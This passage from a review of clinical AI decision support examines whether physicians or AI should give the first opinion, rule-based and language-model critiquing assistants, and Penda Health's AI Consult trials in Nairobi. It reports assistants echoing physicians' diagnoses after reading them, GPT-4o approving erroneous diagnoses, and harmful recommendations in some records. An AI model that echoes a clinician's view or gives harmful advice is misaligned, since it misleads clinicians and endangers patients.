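| AI alone | 87% (median 89.5%) | |

The difference was 3.0 points in favour of the AI going first, with a confidence interval from 1.7 points in favour of the physician going first to 7.6 in favour of the AI. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a difference of 10 points, so it could easily have missed a smaller one.

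The gap was wider on what Everett and colleagues call clinically actionable decisions, meaning the final diagnosis and next steps, which carry 4 of the 19 points. The AI-first group scored 8.9 percentage points higher on these (1.1 to 16), or about a third of a point per case. The researchers compared the groups with a simple t-test that ignores the similarity between cases from the same physician, so the interval should probably be wider, and its lower end is already close to zero.

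Physicians who went first still improved a good deal on these decisions after reading the assistant's reply. Their scores rose in 52 cases, including eight that went from no points to all four, and fell in 12 cases, or 8% of the total. In 11 of those 12, the physician lost a single point, which could happen by replacing the best diagnosis with a merely plausible one. The scores do not show whether the assistant's advice was wrong in those cases or the physician misused good advice.

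### How far the comparison can be trusted

The unaided score of 75% comes from the physician-first group's first answers, so that group's gain is a before-and-after result. Some of it may come from looking at the cases a second time, since no group looked again without AI. The AI-first group's gain does not have this problem, because those physicians answered once and the researchers compared them with the other group's unaided answers. However, the physicians who answered unaided knew that help was coming and had to fit two rounds into the hour, so they may have put less effort into the first. The difference in effort was probably small, since their score almost matches the 74% in the earlier trial by Goh and colleagues.

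The groups were unequal partly because the researchers randomized whole sessions of up to five people. More than half of the AI-first group came from one Boston hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess, compared with about a third of the physician-first group. The main analysis adjusted for differences between physicians and between vignettes, but not between sessions.

The physician-first procedure also failed more often. Six physicians did not always follow it, and some of them pasted in the vignette without their own answers. The assistant also left out the comparison table in 10% of that group's cases. The researchers rightly kept these cases in the analysis, since the same things would happen in a hospital. The physicians who withheld their answers accidentally used something close to the sealed design, but there were too few of them to compare with the others.

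Having the AI go first may have worked well because the assistant was good. It outscored unaided physicians by at least 12 points on these vignettes, so anything that made physicians rely on it more would tend to raise their scores. The results would look the same whether physicians were anchoring on a good answer or reasoning better. The trial provides little evidence about how AI-first physicians would respond to a wrong answer, although one of them did catch a small error. The assistant had reported a fever in a patient whose temperature was 99.6 °F, and it acknowledged the mistake.

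Both orders produced larger gains than the two points that GPT-4 gave physicians in the trial by Goh and colleagues. Everett and colleagues attribute the difference to the design of the assistant. In both orders the assistant read the whole case, whereas physicians given an empty chat box may not have entered all of it, and this could matter more than which opinion came first.

### What the assistant did with the physician's list

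The system prompt told the assistant to complete its own analysis before considering anything the physician had entered. To check whether it did, the researchers took 29 answers from the physician-first group, covering two of the six vignettes. They compared the diagnoses in these answers with the AI's output from the same consultations, in which it had read the physician's answer, and with its output from AI-first consultations on the same vignettes, in which it had not.

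When the assistant had read the physician's three diagnoses, its own list contained all of them in 14 of 29 cases (48%), compared with 1 of 29 (3%) when it had not. Its next steps overlapped completely with the physician's in 15 of 29 cases (52%) in the first set and 7 of 29 (24%) in the second.

The researchers thought of this analysis only after seeing the transcripts, and two vignettes may not represent the other four. They also used GPT-4o to decide whether two phrases meant the same thing. Still, a difference of 14 to 1 is very unlikely to be due to chance, and Lopez and colleagues found an even larger effect when they gave GPT-4o lists from the same trial. Complete overlap requires the assistant to name even the physician's third choice, so the 3% figure does not show that they usually disagreed about the most likely disease.

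If the assistant would have matched the physician's whole list about once in 29 cases on its own, then about 13 of the 14 complete matches occurred because it had read the physician's answer. A physician who saw all her diagnoses on its list should have gained almost no confidence in them from the match. The assistant could still help her, because a list of five can include her three diagnoses and two others, and physicians in this group did improve.

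Software could prevent the echo by sending the model only the case, storing its analysis, and then sending the physician's answer in a separate request for comparison. Everett and colleagues did not test such a sealed design.

### Heart sounds and a failing AI

Going first may also help a clinician to notice when an AI is wrong. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested this with 48 participants in Germany, 18 of whom were final-year medical students. Each classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with help from an AI that they were told had been 96% accurate in validation. The researchers had edited the AI's recommendations by hand so that it was correct on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the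 last ten, the on-screen picture of the sound also came from a different recording, as a further clue that something had failed.

Half of the participants saw the recommendation before hearing the recording. The others listened, answered and rated their confidence, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer. Answering first is a form of what psychologists call cognitive forcing, which makes people think about a problem before they receive advice.

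Final accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last, and committing to an answer before seeing the AI's made no overall difference (p = 0.72). In the last block, participants who committed first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. The gap is about 1.7 times its standard error, so chance alone would produce one at least that large roughly one time in eleven. The experiment provides weak evidence that committing first does harm and none that it protects participants.

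Because every recommendation in the last block was wrong, the AI contradicted every right answer and agreed with every wrong one. The committed group's unaided accuracy stayed about the same throughout, so their final scores fell below it because they gave up right answers. Their confidence in their unaided answers also dropped as the AI got worse. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that participants who had heard about the 96% doubted themselves before they doubted the AI. The blocks always came in the same order, though, so tiredness could also have lowered their confidence. Only six of the 48 mentioned that the AI had become less reliable, and only 18 said so when asked whether the system had changed.

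Other experiments are consistent with this. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, dermatologists classified 24 cases alone and then again with AI support. Their accuracy still fell by 7% when the advice was wrong, and it rose by 3% when the advice was right. Participants in the eardrum study by Hedman and colleagues also answered first, and they gave up about half of the correct diagnoses that the AI contradicted. Neither study had an AI-first group, but both show that people easily give up an answer they have already recorded. The mammogram experiment by Pesapane and colleagues tested both orders, and altered ratings misled the radiologists about as often whether or not they had rated the images first.

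### Knee scans and heart tracings

*Rams, Hounds and White Boxes* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2023) makes the strongest published case for having the AI give the first opinion. It reports one experiment in which 12 radiologists read 240 knee MRI scans and another in which 44 cardiology residents and specialists read 20 heart tracings. The AI was simulated, with an accuracy of 80% on the scans and 70% on the tracings, and its advice did not depend on the reader's opinion. For half of the scans, the radiologists saw the AI's diagnosis beside the images, and for the other half they answered first. For the tracings, the researchers randomly assigned each reader to one order.

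Readers sometimes also saw an explanation, either a heatmap for the scans or a written passage for the tracings. A cardiologist wrote the passages and made 40% of them wrong or not fully relevant.

| Readers | Alone | Reader first, then AI | Reader first, then AI with explanation | AI first | AI first, with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans, less expert | 77% | 84% | 73% | 81% | 83% |
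| Knee scans, more expert | 81% | 85% | 80% | 85% | 86% |
| Heart tracings, novices | 45% | 63% | 67% | 83% | 82% |
| Heart tracings, experts | 66% | 68% | 69% | 82% | 82% |

Averaged over all conditions, readers in both experiments were significantly more accurate when the AI went first. On the knee scans, that advantage came entirely from the conditions with heatmaps. Without heatmaps, the more expert radiologists scored the same in either order, and the less expert ones did slightly better when they answered first. Radiologists who answered first and then saw a heatmap scored poorly, perhaps because heatmaps made bad advice more convincing, as Cabitza and colleagues suspect. But the radiologists read different scans in each condition, so those 60 scans may have been harder.

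The heart-tracing result is much larger, but almost too good to be true. Novices reading alone were right 45% of the time, and the AI 70%. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would be wrong in 16.5% of cases (0.55 × 0.30), so a novice who always chose correctly between her own answer and the AI's would score 83.5%. Novices in the AI-first group scored 83%. To do that, they would have had to recognise the right answer almost every time they or the AI had it, which is implausible for readers who do so badly alone.

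Seeing the AI's answer could have given the clinicians ideas that neither they nor the AI had at the start. The AI-first group may also have contained better readers. The researchers matched the groups for expertise, but the AI-first group never read a tracing unaided, so nobody can check whether the two groups were equally skilled at the start.

Cabitza and colleagues offer two explanations for the advantage of AI-first readers. People who have already answered may defend their answer when the AI disagrees and stop thinking when it agrees. Or the AI's answer may replace the reader's gut feeling, leaving the reader free to examine that answer more carefully. The experiments tested neither explanation, and participants in the heart-sound experiment readily gave up right answers they had already given, which is hard to reconcile with the first.

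### An AI that asks instead of answering

Some AI assistants give no diagnosis, so the clinician has nothing to anchor on. Bihorac (2026), in *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis*, describes a trial of this approach by Fan and colleagues among fourth-year medical students in China. One AI gave answers on request. Another asked students to explain their reasoning and never gave an answer. A week after the researchers withdrew the tools, the students tried to diagnose one difficult case without help. Among students who had started with the questioning AI alone, 24.6% got it right, compared with 14.4% of those who could ask for answers from the start and 9% of those who had worked without AI.

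The trial measured what students learned, not how well a clinician performs while using the assistant. It also used a single case, and the analysis covered only 389 of the 496 randomized students. If weaker students dropped out more often from one group than another, the percentages would be misleading. Even so, the students who worked alone did worst, so thinking about a case before seeing an answer was probably not enough. The questions may have helped by giving students a way forward when they were stuck, as Bihorac argues.

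### Whether to commit first

Brode (2026), in a review in *JAMA Internal Medicine* that Bihorac summarises, advises clinicians to form their own assessment before consulting AI and asks developers to build that opportunity into their software. The experiments do not show that this prevents errors. In the trials by Everett, Schlicker and Cabitza and their respective colleagues, clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored at least as well overall as those who gave their own first. The AI outperformed the physicians in Everett's trial, which favours relying on it. But committing to an opinion first gave no protection in the heart-sound experiment either, where the AI ended up much worse than the participants.

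There are better reasons for clinicians to answer first. If the clinician and the AI each reach a diagnosis without access to the other's answer, the clinician can treat their agreement as evidence. A record of unaided answers would also let a hospital check whether its AI improves diagnoses and whether its staff are losing skill. For this reason, Cabitza and colleagues recommend that clinicians answer first at the start of any such project and at regular intervals afterwards, despite their own results. If the result from the Chinese students holds up, trainees may also gain more from working through a case with a few good questions than from reading a finished answer.

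Physicians in the trial by Everett and colleagues spent about a minute longer per case when they gave the first opinion than when the AI did, a difference that could be due to chance. Excluding the six physicians who strayed from the procedure increased the difference to a minute and a half, which was statistically significant. A delay of that length matters much more for a routine patient in a busy clinic than for a puzzling one on a ward.

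Brode's advice is incomplete if the software then passes the clinician's assessment to the model, as it did in that trial. Bihorac would ask anyone selling a diagnostic tool for a sealed demonstration, in which the physician and the AI get the same case, each records an impression before seeing the other's, and the seller shows what happens when they disagree. Recording impressions separately seems the right default on present evidence, because it takes no more effort than asking the clinician to go first and stops the model from repeating the clinician's list. It is unknown whether this leads to more correct diagnoses than the other orders.

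Finding out whether the order matters would take a much larger trial. Everett and colleagues calculated that they needed 225 cases to detect a 10-point difference between the two orders. The number of cases required is inversely proportional to the square of the difference, so detecting the 3-point difference they observed would take about 2,500 cases, or nearly 700 physicians if each completed as many cases as in their trial.

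## Assistants built to critique a clinician's diagnosis or plan

Keeping the clinician's and the AI's opinions independent helps only if someone then compares them. A busy physician who is shown a ranked list of five diseases still has to notice where it conflicts with her own view and decide whether the conflict matters. A critiquing assistant makes this comparison for her by reviewing her diagnosis or plan alongside the patient's data and pointing out faults. Researchers were building such programs by the early 1980s, and a network of clinics in Nairobi has now tested one based on a language model in tens of thousands of real visits.

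### From the chart to the comment

Suppose the emergency physician records her chest-pain patient's findings, enters "heart attack" as the diagnosis and orders an anti-clotting drug. The assistant works from the record, so it can't consider a fact she left out. If she measured the blood pressure in only one arm, the assistant can at best point out that the other reading is missing. It also needs her reasons, which records rarely contain. Johan van der Lei (1991), in *Critiquing Based on Computer-Stored Medical Records*, gives the example of a beta-blocker, which a doctor might prescribe for high blood pressure or for anxiety. If the assistant guesses the wrong purpose, it will object to a sensible prescription.

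The assistant then forms its own assessment of the patient. If the software has already passed her diagnosis to a language model, the model may repeat it, and the comparison will then find no disagreement. Some critiquing programs form no assessment of their own. In *Critiquing*, a 1994 proposal for a trauma care assistant, Abigail Gertner describes programs that only check a design against fixed constraints, such as building codes for a kitchen. A medical equivalent might block anti-clotting drugs for anybody with a recorded bleeding disorder. It would not block them for the man with chest pain, because nobody has recorded his torn artery yet.

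Comparing the two assessments is difficult because the same diagnosis can have different names, such as "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction", and a missing scan may be an oversight or a deliberate choice. The assistant must then decide which differences deserve a comment. Gertner would leave out anything the physician already knows, anything every user of the system would know, and trivial differences of preference. The warning about the scan can get lost among remarks on the aspirin dose if the filter is too loose, or be removed if it is too strict.

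The comment also has to arrive before the drug is given. Gertner points out that a physician can withdraw an order until somebody carries it out, so a critique can still help the patient after the drug is ordered.

### Critics built from rules

*Medical Plan-Analysis* (Miller, 1983) described ATTENDING, a program that commented on a physician's plan for anaesthetising a patient. Most medical programs of the time took a patient's details and returned a solution, which Miller thought amounted to telling physicians how to practise. Because the same patient can often be anaesthetised in several acceptable ways, ATTENDING instead discussed the risks of the physician's own choices, suggested alternatives and confirmed the choices its rules allowed. Miller was using it experimentally to teach residents.

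Miller later applied the idea to diagnosis in a program called ICON. A radiologist entered a proposed diagnosis and the findings from a chest X-ray, and ICON produced a discussion of how the findings related to that diagnosis and which further findings would help settle it.

Langlotz and Shortliffe developed a critiquing version of ONCOCIN, a system that recommended cancer treatments based on established protocols, because its users disliked having to justify each override. The new version still worked out its own plan but withheld it until the physician had entered hers. It then compared the two step by step and listed the significant differences, which she could ask it to explain. Because ONCOCIN derived its plan from the protocols and not from the physician's plan, it could not simply copy hers. Gertner considered the question-and-answer format too slow and awkward for emergencies.

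Van der Lei's program, HyperCritic, read the electronic records of Dutch general practitioners and commented on how they treated high blood pressure, without needing to ask them questions. To test it, van der Lei had HyperCritic and eight physicians review the records of 20 patients, covering 243 visits. The physicians then judged all the comments, not knowing that a program had written some of them.

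| Physicians who judged the comment correct | Comments HyperCritic made | Comments only physicians made |
|---|---|---|
| 6 to 8 of 8 | 118 (70%) | 142 (47%) |
| 4 or 5 | 41 (24%) | 74 (25%) |
| 3 or fewer | 10 (6%) | 83 (28%) |

HyperCritic made few comments that most physicians rejected, and 20 of its widely accepted comments had not occurred to any of the eight. Each physician judged his own comments, which probably makes the right-hand column look better than it should. Van der Lei's main figure, that 94% of HyperCritic's comments were correct, uses a looser standard than the table because it counts HyperCritic as a ninth judge. The program's own vote was enough to make a comment correct when the physicians split evenly.

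HyperCritic did much worse on diagnosis. It missed 142 of the 260 comments that at least six physicians accepted, and 93 of those 142 were about the diagnosis. The program did not question the doctor's diagnosis of high blood pressure, and if the routine tests were normal, it also accepted the doctor's conclusion that there was no underlying cause. It did not comment on one patient's recent severe blow to the head, which can raise blood pressure temporarily. A doctor who took the lack of a comment as approval would have been falsely reassured, even though the program contained no language model and had no tendency to please anyone.

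This test measured only whether experts agreed with the comments. Guerlain, Smith and colleagues (1995), in *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)*, tested whether a critiquing program changed the decisions of hospital technologists who identify antibodies in patients' blood. Some of these antibodies can cause dangerous reactions to donated blood. One group solved four cases with the program and another solved them without decision support. The group with the program misdiagnosed significantly less often (p < 0.000005).

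Chance is therefore a very unlikely explanation. But because the control group had no help of any kind, the experiment shows only that a critic can be better than nothing, not whether a program that simply gave its own answer would have done as well. A related study, *Dealing with brittleness in the design of expert systems for immunohematology*, compared several designs for the same task. Brittleness is an expert system's tendency to fail on cases its designers did not foresee. A critic may have an advantage in those cases, because the technologist has already worked on the problem and has her own answer to defend.

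### One wrong diagnosis, two replies

A language model can comment on almost any diagnosis, including ones nobody has written rules for, but the kind of comment it makes depends heavily on the software's prompt. Suppose the physician's note records everything about the man with chest pain, including the two blood pressure readings, and ends with her diagnosis of a heart attack and her order for an anti-clotting drug.

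If she asks whether the plan looks reasonable, she may get a confirming reply: "This fits a heart attack. He smokes, his father had a heart attack at 60, and his troponin is raised. Start the drug as planned and repeat the troponin in a few hours." The facts are all correct, but she already knew them.

A critiquing assistant might reply to the same note: "A heart attack does not explain why his blood pressure is 30 points lower in the left arm. A torn aorta would, and it can also raise troponin. The drug you have ordered could worsen the bleeding. Measure both arms again now, and if the difference persists, get a CT scan before giving it." The reply gives a finding that her diagnosis doesn't explain, another diagnosis that would explain it, the harm if she is wrong, and a test that could show which diagnosis is right. She can recheck the blood pressures herself in a minute, without trusting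 the model.

Instructing the model to argue against the diagnosis is the obvious way to get such replies, but the model will then argue against correct diagnoses too. If the next patient is having a heart attack and has equal blood pressure in both arms, the model can still write that sudden, severe pain suggests a torn aorta and that a scan would be prudent. Since the model would have objected either way, the objection alone should not change the clinician's confidence. Only its content can help, and this objection identifies no finding that a heart attack leaves unexplained. Acting on it could delay treatment for a patient who needs it quickly.

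She therefore needs to be able to tell the two objections apart. The written reasons misled laypeople about skin photographs, which suggests that this is difficult, at least in cases where she knows little.

Tim Miller, a computer scientist, proposed a different arrangement in *Explainable AI Is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023). He would have software stop recommending an answer and instead show the evidence for and against each hypothesis a person is considering. For the man with chest pain, the display might look like this:

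| Diagnosis | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | Chest pain, smoking, family history, raised troponin | Does not explain the difference between the arms |
| Clot in the lungs | Sudden chest pain, raised troponin | Does not explain the difference between the arms |
| Torn aorta | Sudden, severe pain, high blood pressure, difference between the arms | None recorded |

The raised troponin does little to distinguish the three conditions, since all of them can cause it, and a paragraph defending any single diagnosis would probably not mention this. The display also doesn't give the physician an answer to copy or be reassured by. But its usefulness depends on which diagnoses it lists. If the software covers only the ones she names, and she has thought only of a heart attack and a clot, the difference in blood pressure between the arms appears as an unexplained finding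 that counts against both. That might prompt her to look for a third explanation, or she might blame a badly fitted cuff.

In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the comparison table in the assistant's reply contained short criticisms of each physician's diagnoses, but the researchers did not test those criticisms separately from the rest of the reply.

### AI Consult, a critic for every visit

The largest test of a critiquing assistant took place at Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who train for three years, complete a one-year internship and treat nearly every kind of complaint.

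Penda introduced the first version of its assistant, AI Consult, in February 2024. Clinicians had to click a button to get a language model's comments on a visit, and they did so in about 60% of visits. Penda's own quality team audited 100 cases and found no unsafe output. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues, 2026), a panel of physicians reviewed 1,469 records from July to September 2024 and found actively harmful recommendations in 115 of them (7.8%). At that rate, a sample of 100 cases would have about a 1 in 3,000 chance of containing no harmful advice. The two sets of reviewers must have used different standards, or the system's output must have changed between the reviews.

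In 67 of those 115 cases, the harmful recommendation appeared in the clinician's final notes. In 118 records, the clinician removed a risk that had been in the first version of the notes. The benefits outnumbered the harms, but not by much. Clinicians changed nothing in 62% of the records, which makes it more worrying that over half of the harmful suggestions ended up in the notes. (Some clinicians may have been planning the harmful step anyway, as in any false confirmation.)

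*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied the redesigned version, which runs without a click. Whenever a clinician finishes typing in an important field, such as the history, the diagnosis or the medications, the software sends the record so far to GPT-4o. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green appears as a tick, yellow as a bell that the clinician can ignore, and red as a pop-up that she must acknowledge before continuing but can still overrule.

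From January to April 2025, Penda gave this version to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. The software also ran for the other half but hid its alerts, so the researchers could count the alerts those clinicians would have seen. After some clinicians left, 57 had visible alerts and 49 did not. Together they handled 39,579 visits. Physicians who did not know which group a visit came from rated a random sample of 5,666 records for errors. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

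| Kind of error | Share of visits without alerts, and with them | Relative reduction after the first month (95% confidence interval) | Relative reduction in the first month |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28%, 19% | 31.8% (21.9 to 40.5) | 16.7% |
| Tests | 35%, 31% | 10.3% (1.0 to 18.8) | 13.8% |
| Diagnosis | 35%, 29% | 16.0% (6.9 to 24.2) | 6.4% |
| Treatment | 57%, 49% | 12.7% (6.8 to 18.3) | 4.3% |

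(The shares in the second column follow from the published reductions and from the number of visits per error avoided, so they are approximate.)

The improvement in diagnosis amounts to one fewer error in about every 18 visits. The raters often disagreed about what counted as an error, which makes the exact rates uncertain but should not favour either group. A more serious concern is that they judged written records, and a fuller note can make the same care look better. Clinicians with visible alerts wrote longer notes, about 600 characters against 490 by the end, partly because the alerts prompted clinicians to add detail. But raters also found fewer inappropriate prescriptions in this group, which longer notes alone would not explain well.

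### How clinicians' response to the alerts changed

At first, clinicians with visible alerts largely ignored them. In both groups, 35% to 40% of visits ended with at least one unresolved red alert. Penda then made the software faster, had respected colleagues coach the others, and sent each clinician their own rate of unresolved alerts and their rank among peers. The share of visits ending with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% in the group with visible alerts and stayed at about 40% in the other.

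Korom and colleagues conclude that this active support made the tool more effective. The reductions in diagnosis and treatment errors were larger after the first month, but the differences between the two periods could be due to chance. The software also improved during the first month, so the coaching can't account for all of the gain.

The clinicians also seem to have learned from the alerts. The share of visits in which the first check of any field was red fell from 45% to 35% for those who could see the alerts, and stayed between 45% and 50% for those who could not. Those who saw the alerts may have been practising better medicine before any prompt, or they may have learned which details to type to avoid a pop-up. The colours alone can't distinguish these explanations.

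Ranking clinicians by unresolved alerts rewards them for clearing GPT-4o's alerts, whether or not the alerts are right. By the end of the rollout, the most compliant tenth of clinicians ended almost no visits with a red alert. But when a diagnosis still had a red alert at the end of a visit, the physician raters found an error only 46% of the time. Clinicians who resolve every alert are probably changing some decisions that were fine, or rewording their notes until the alert disappears.

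A green tick was also imperfect evidence that a diagnosis was correct. The raters found errors in 20.5% of the diagnoses that ended in green, compared with 35.3% of those that ended in yellow, so clinicians sometimes saw a tick beside a diagnosis that contained an error. This is hard to avoid because GPT-4o reads the clinician's diagnosis before judging it, and Lopez and colleagues found that GPT-4o was among the models most misled by clinicians' faulty notes. Penda could test whether GPT-4o echoes clinicians by removing the diagnosis from a sample of records, asking GPT-4o for its own, and counting how often its answer conflicts with a diagnosis it had marked green.

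Two deaths show why it matters whether a clinician sees the software's comments. A young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat died after seeing a clinician whose alerts were hidden. The software had logged several red alerts recommending a closer examination of the heart and lungs. An infant with low oxygen died in the group with visible alerts. The software had recommended giving oxygen, but pop-ups did not appear reliably that early in the rollout, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw the recommendation.

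### A randomized trial with patients' outcomes

Korom and colleagues found no clear benefit for patients. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of the patients whose clinicians saw alerts said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Callers reached fewer than two in five patients.

Different researchers led a second trial, which focused mainly on patients' outcomes. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (June 2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned higher-level care or had a safety event such as a missed diagnosis. Physicians who did not know the clinician's group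 decided which cases counted as treatment failures.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for the clinic and the clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI Consult, with a confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. The raw and adjusted results point in opposite directions, probably because the two groups were spread differently across clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of the patients with AI Consult and 9% of those without it, while another supplied 2% and 13%. If treatment fails more often at some clinics, the raw comparison partly reflects differences between clinics. The adjustment should correct for this, but with only 196 failures in total, the result depends heavily on the adjustment.

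The estimates favoured AI Consult in 14 of the 16 clinics, but the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average, so this count is weaker support than it seems.

The trial was large enough to detect a halving of treatment failures, which was an optimistic target. Treatment errors fell by about 13% in the earlier rollout, and if treatment failures fell by the same proportion, detecting the change would take well over 100,000 patients. The result therefore makes a large benefit unlikely but leaves a modest one possible. Care in the control group may also have been better than usual, because the trial began four days after the rollout ended and some of the group's clinicians had probably just spent months learning from the alerts.

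The reviewers found that records from the AI Consult group had 1.74 times the odds of an appropriate diagnosis and 1.71 times the odds of an appropriate treatment plan. A 2026 press release from NIHR Birmingham BRC, a research centre involved in the trial, is headlined *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. That is a fair summary if the records reflect what clinicians did, but the same doubt about longer notes applies here.

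A clinical officer named Njeri described one such decision in WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*. She suspected that an infant had a cold, and a yellow alert recommended checking his heart. She listened and heard a whoosh, a sign of a possible heart defect, which a specialist confirmed. This was a true conflict, and the alert worked as intended because it led her to examine the infant rather than simply accept a different diagnosis, though one story cannot show how often this happens.

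An expert panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial. It judged 92% of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered their response unjustified in 716 cases. Clinicians ignored only 232 alerts, so in at least 484 of the unjustified cases they had followed some of the advice. The most common failing was therefore probably to follow only part of it. Unlike the earlier rollout, the trial added no incentives to respond.

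The panel's 92% does not necessarily conflict with the earlier finding that only 46% of diagnoses left in red contained an error, because different people judged different things. An alert about a missing blood pressure reading is appropriate advice even if the diagnosis is right. The 46% also excludes alerts that clinicians had already acted on, which may have been more convincing.

### When objections do more harm than good

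An objection can cost a patient the right diagnosis. If clinicians respond as the dermatologists in the melanoma experiment did, giving way to 55% of correct objections and 44% of wrong ones, a critic corrects more diagnoses than it spoils only if more than about 44% of its objections are right. (If the share is q, the gains are 0.55q and the losses 0.44(1 − q), which are equal when q is 0.44.)

How hard that is depends on how often the clinicians are initially wrong. For a critic that objects to 80% of wrong diagnoses, the table shows how many right ones it can also object to before it does more harm than good.

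| Clinicians' diagnoses that are wrong | Wrong diagnoses it objects to, per 1,000 cases | Right diagnoses it can object to before the losses match the gains |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 280 | 350 of 650 (54%) |
| 10% | 80 | 100 of 900 (11%) |
| 5% | 40 | 50 of 950 (5%) |

The same critic could therefore help patients at a clinic with many errors and harm them at a specialist hospital. Penda's rate of diagnostic errors was close to the one in the top row, so a critic was more likely to help there. The calculation treats every error as equally serious, although missing a torn aorta is far worse than ordering an unnecessary scan. It also assumes that clinicians judge objections as poorly as the dermatologists did when they saw little more than a contrary label. Clinicians may do better when the objection names a fact they can check.

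The second drawback is alert fatigue, which builds up over time as clinicians see so many warnings that they stop reading them, including the ones that matter. Early versions of AI Consult's pop-ups caused it quickly. In one fault, acknowledging a red alert triggered another check before the clinician had finished typing, which could produce another red alert and repeat the cycle. The model also flagged gaps in patients' histories so often that Penda relaxed the threshold, although its team thought the missing questions were reasonable ones to ask. Penda had to choose between missing some errors and losing its clinicians' attention. Van der Lei described the same dilemma in 1991, warning that a program tuned to catch more errors would also produce more false objections, which might antagonise doctors.

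Penda did not entirely avoid the problem. Even after the improvements, the first check came back red in about a third of visits. Some clinicians complained about the number of prompts and particular false alarms, such as a red alert for prescribing an injection to a patient who was vomiting and could not keep tablets down. The clinicians with the most unresolved alerts left more of them unresolved towards the end of the rollout, which Korom and colleagues suspect was a sign of disengagement.

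During the rollout, visits also took longer when alerts were visible (a median of 16.4 minutes, compared with 13.0 without them). That difference would add more than an hour to a day of 20 patients. In the later trial, the median was 11 minutes in both groups. The results may differ because the studies measured time differently, or because clinicians in the later trial were no longer under pressure to clear their alerts and so did less about them.

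## Training, warnings and legal pressure on clinicians

Hospitals can also leave the AI's advice unchanged and try to change how clinicians respond to it, through training, warnings or a screen that helps them check it. Clinicians face legal pressure too, because a doctor who overrules an AI and turns out to be wrong may have to defend that choice in court.

### What a course can take credit for

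The physicians in Pakistan who scored 14 points lower after receiving planted errors had all completed 20 hours of AI training, so a course of that length does not fully protect physicians from bad advice. Neither that trial nor the earlier AI-literacy trial had an untrained group, so it is unclear whether the course helped at all. In the earlier trial, access to ChatGPT-4o raised scores by 27.5 points. The trial can't show whether untrained physicians would have gained just as much from the same access, in which case the course added nothing, or only, say, 10 points, in which case the course accounted for most of the gain.

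To measure a training course's effect, researchers have to randomly assign which physicians take it. If the study also plants errors in the AI's advice, it needs four groups, with trained and untrained physicians each given either sound or flawed advice. Suppose untrained physicians scored 25 points lower with flawed advice than with sound advice, and trained physicians scored 14 points lower. The course might have prevented 11 points of harm, or it might have made physicians suspicious of all advice, which would also narrow the gap by lowering scores with sound advice. Researchers could distinguish these explanations only by comparing trained and untrained physicians who received sound advice.

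Attempts to teach clinicians to notice their own biases have had mixed results. *If I Had All the Time in the World* (Bach, Nørgaard and colleagues, 2023) describes a controlled trial by Sherbino and colleagues in which medical students who took such training made no fewer diagnostic errors than those who did not. Royce and colleagues object that such studies bear little resemblance to real clinical reasoning and so could miss a benefit.

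### Reminders to doubt the AI

A June 2026 trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, added a nudge to AI training. A nudge is a small change in how a choice is presented that leaves every option open. The 72 AI-trained physicians worked on six vignettes with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and the researchers planted errors in the advice for three. Because every physician was trained, the trial could measure only what the nudge adds to training. Its effect might be larger or smaller in a hospital whose staff have had no training.

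A nudge works if physicians reject more of the wrong advice without also rejecting more of the right advice. Counting both kinds of rejection together can mislead, because half of the advice in this trial was wrong. Suppose physicians answer a yes-or-no question correctly 66% of the time on their own, and a warning makes them ten percentage points less likely to defer to the AI when it contradicts them. If the AI is wrong half the time and its mistakes are unrelated to theirs, the warning would preserve 33 right answers per 1,000 cases and block 17 corrections. In the melanoma experiment, where the AI was right about 80% of the time, the same warning would have preserved about 10 right answers per 1,000 cases and blocked 24 corrections. A warning that looks useful in a trial with many planted errors could therefore do harm in a clinic.

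Warnings of this sort also do little about mistakes that the clinician and the AI share. The physicians Rosenbacke interviewed already looked hard for the AI's errors when it contradicted them, but were less vigilant when it agreed. In the melanoma data, the AI agreed two-thirds of the time, and a reminder shown that often risks causing alert fatigue.

### Four X-rays to compare

Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues (2024), in *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology*, gave physicians evidence to check instead of a warning. The screen shows the AI's diagnosis of a chest X-ray beside four other X-rays that physicians have confirmed as examples of that diagnosis. If the AI reports fluid around the lungs, the radiologist sees four X-rays showing it and judges whether her patient's looks similar. The software finds the images for her, but she can still accept the diagnosis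 without looking at them.

Sixty-nine physicians, 25 of them radiologists, each diagnosed 12 X-rays by choosing from 14 options. Each physician saw three X-rays in each of four randomly assigned formats. The AI was a real model, but the researchers picked images so that it would diagnose two-thirds of them correctly.

| What physicians saw | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
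|---|---|---|
| No AI | 45% | 24% |
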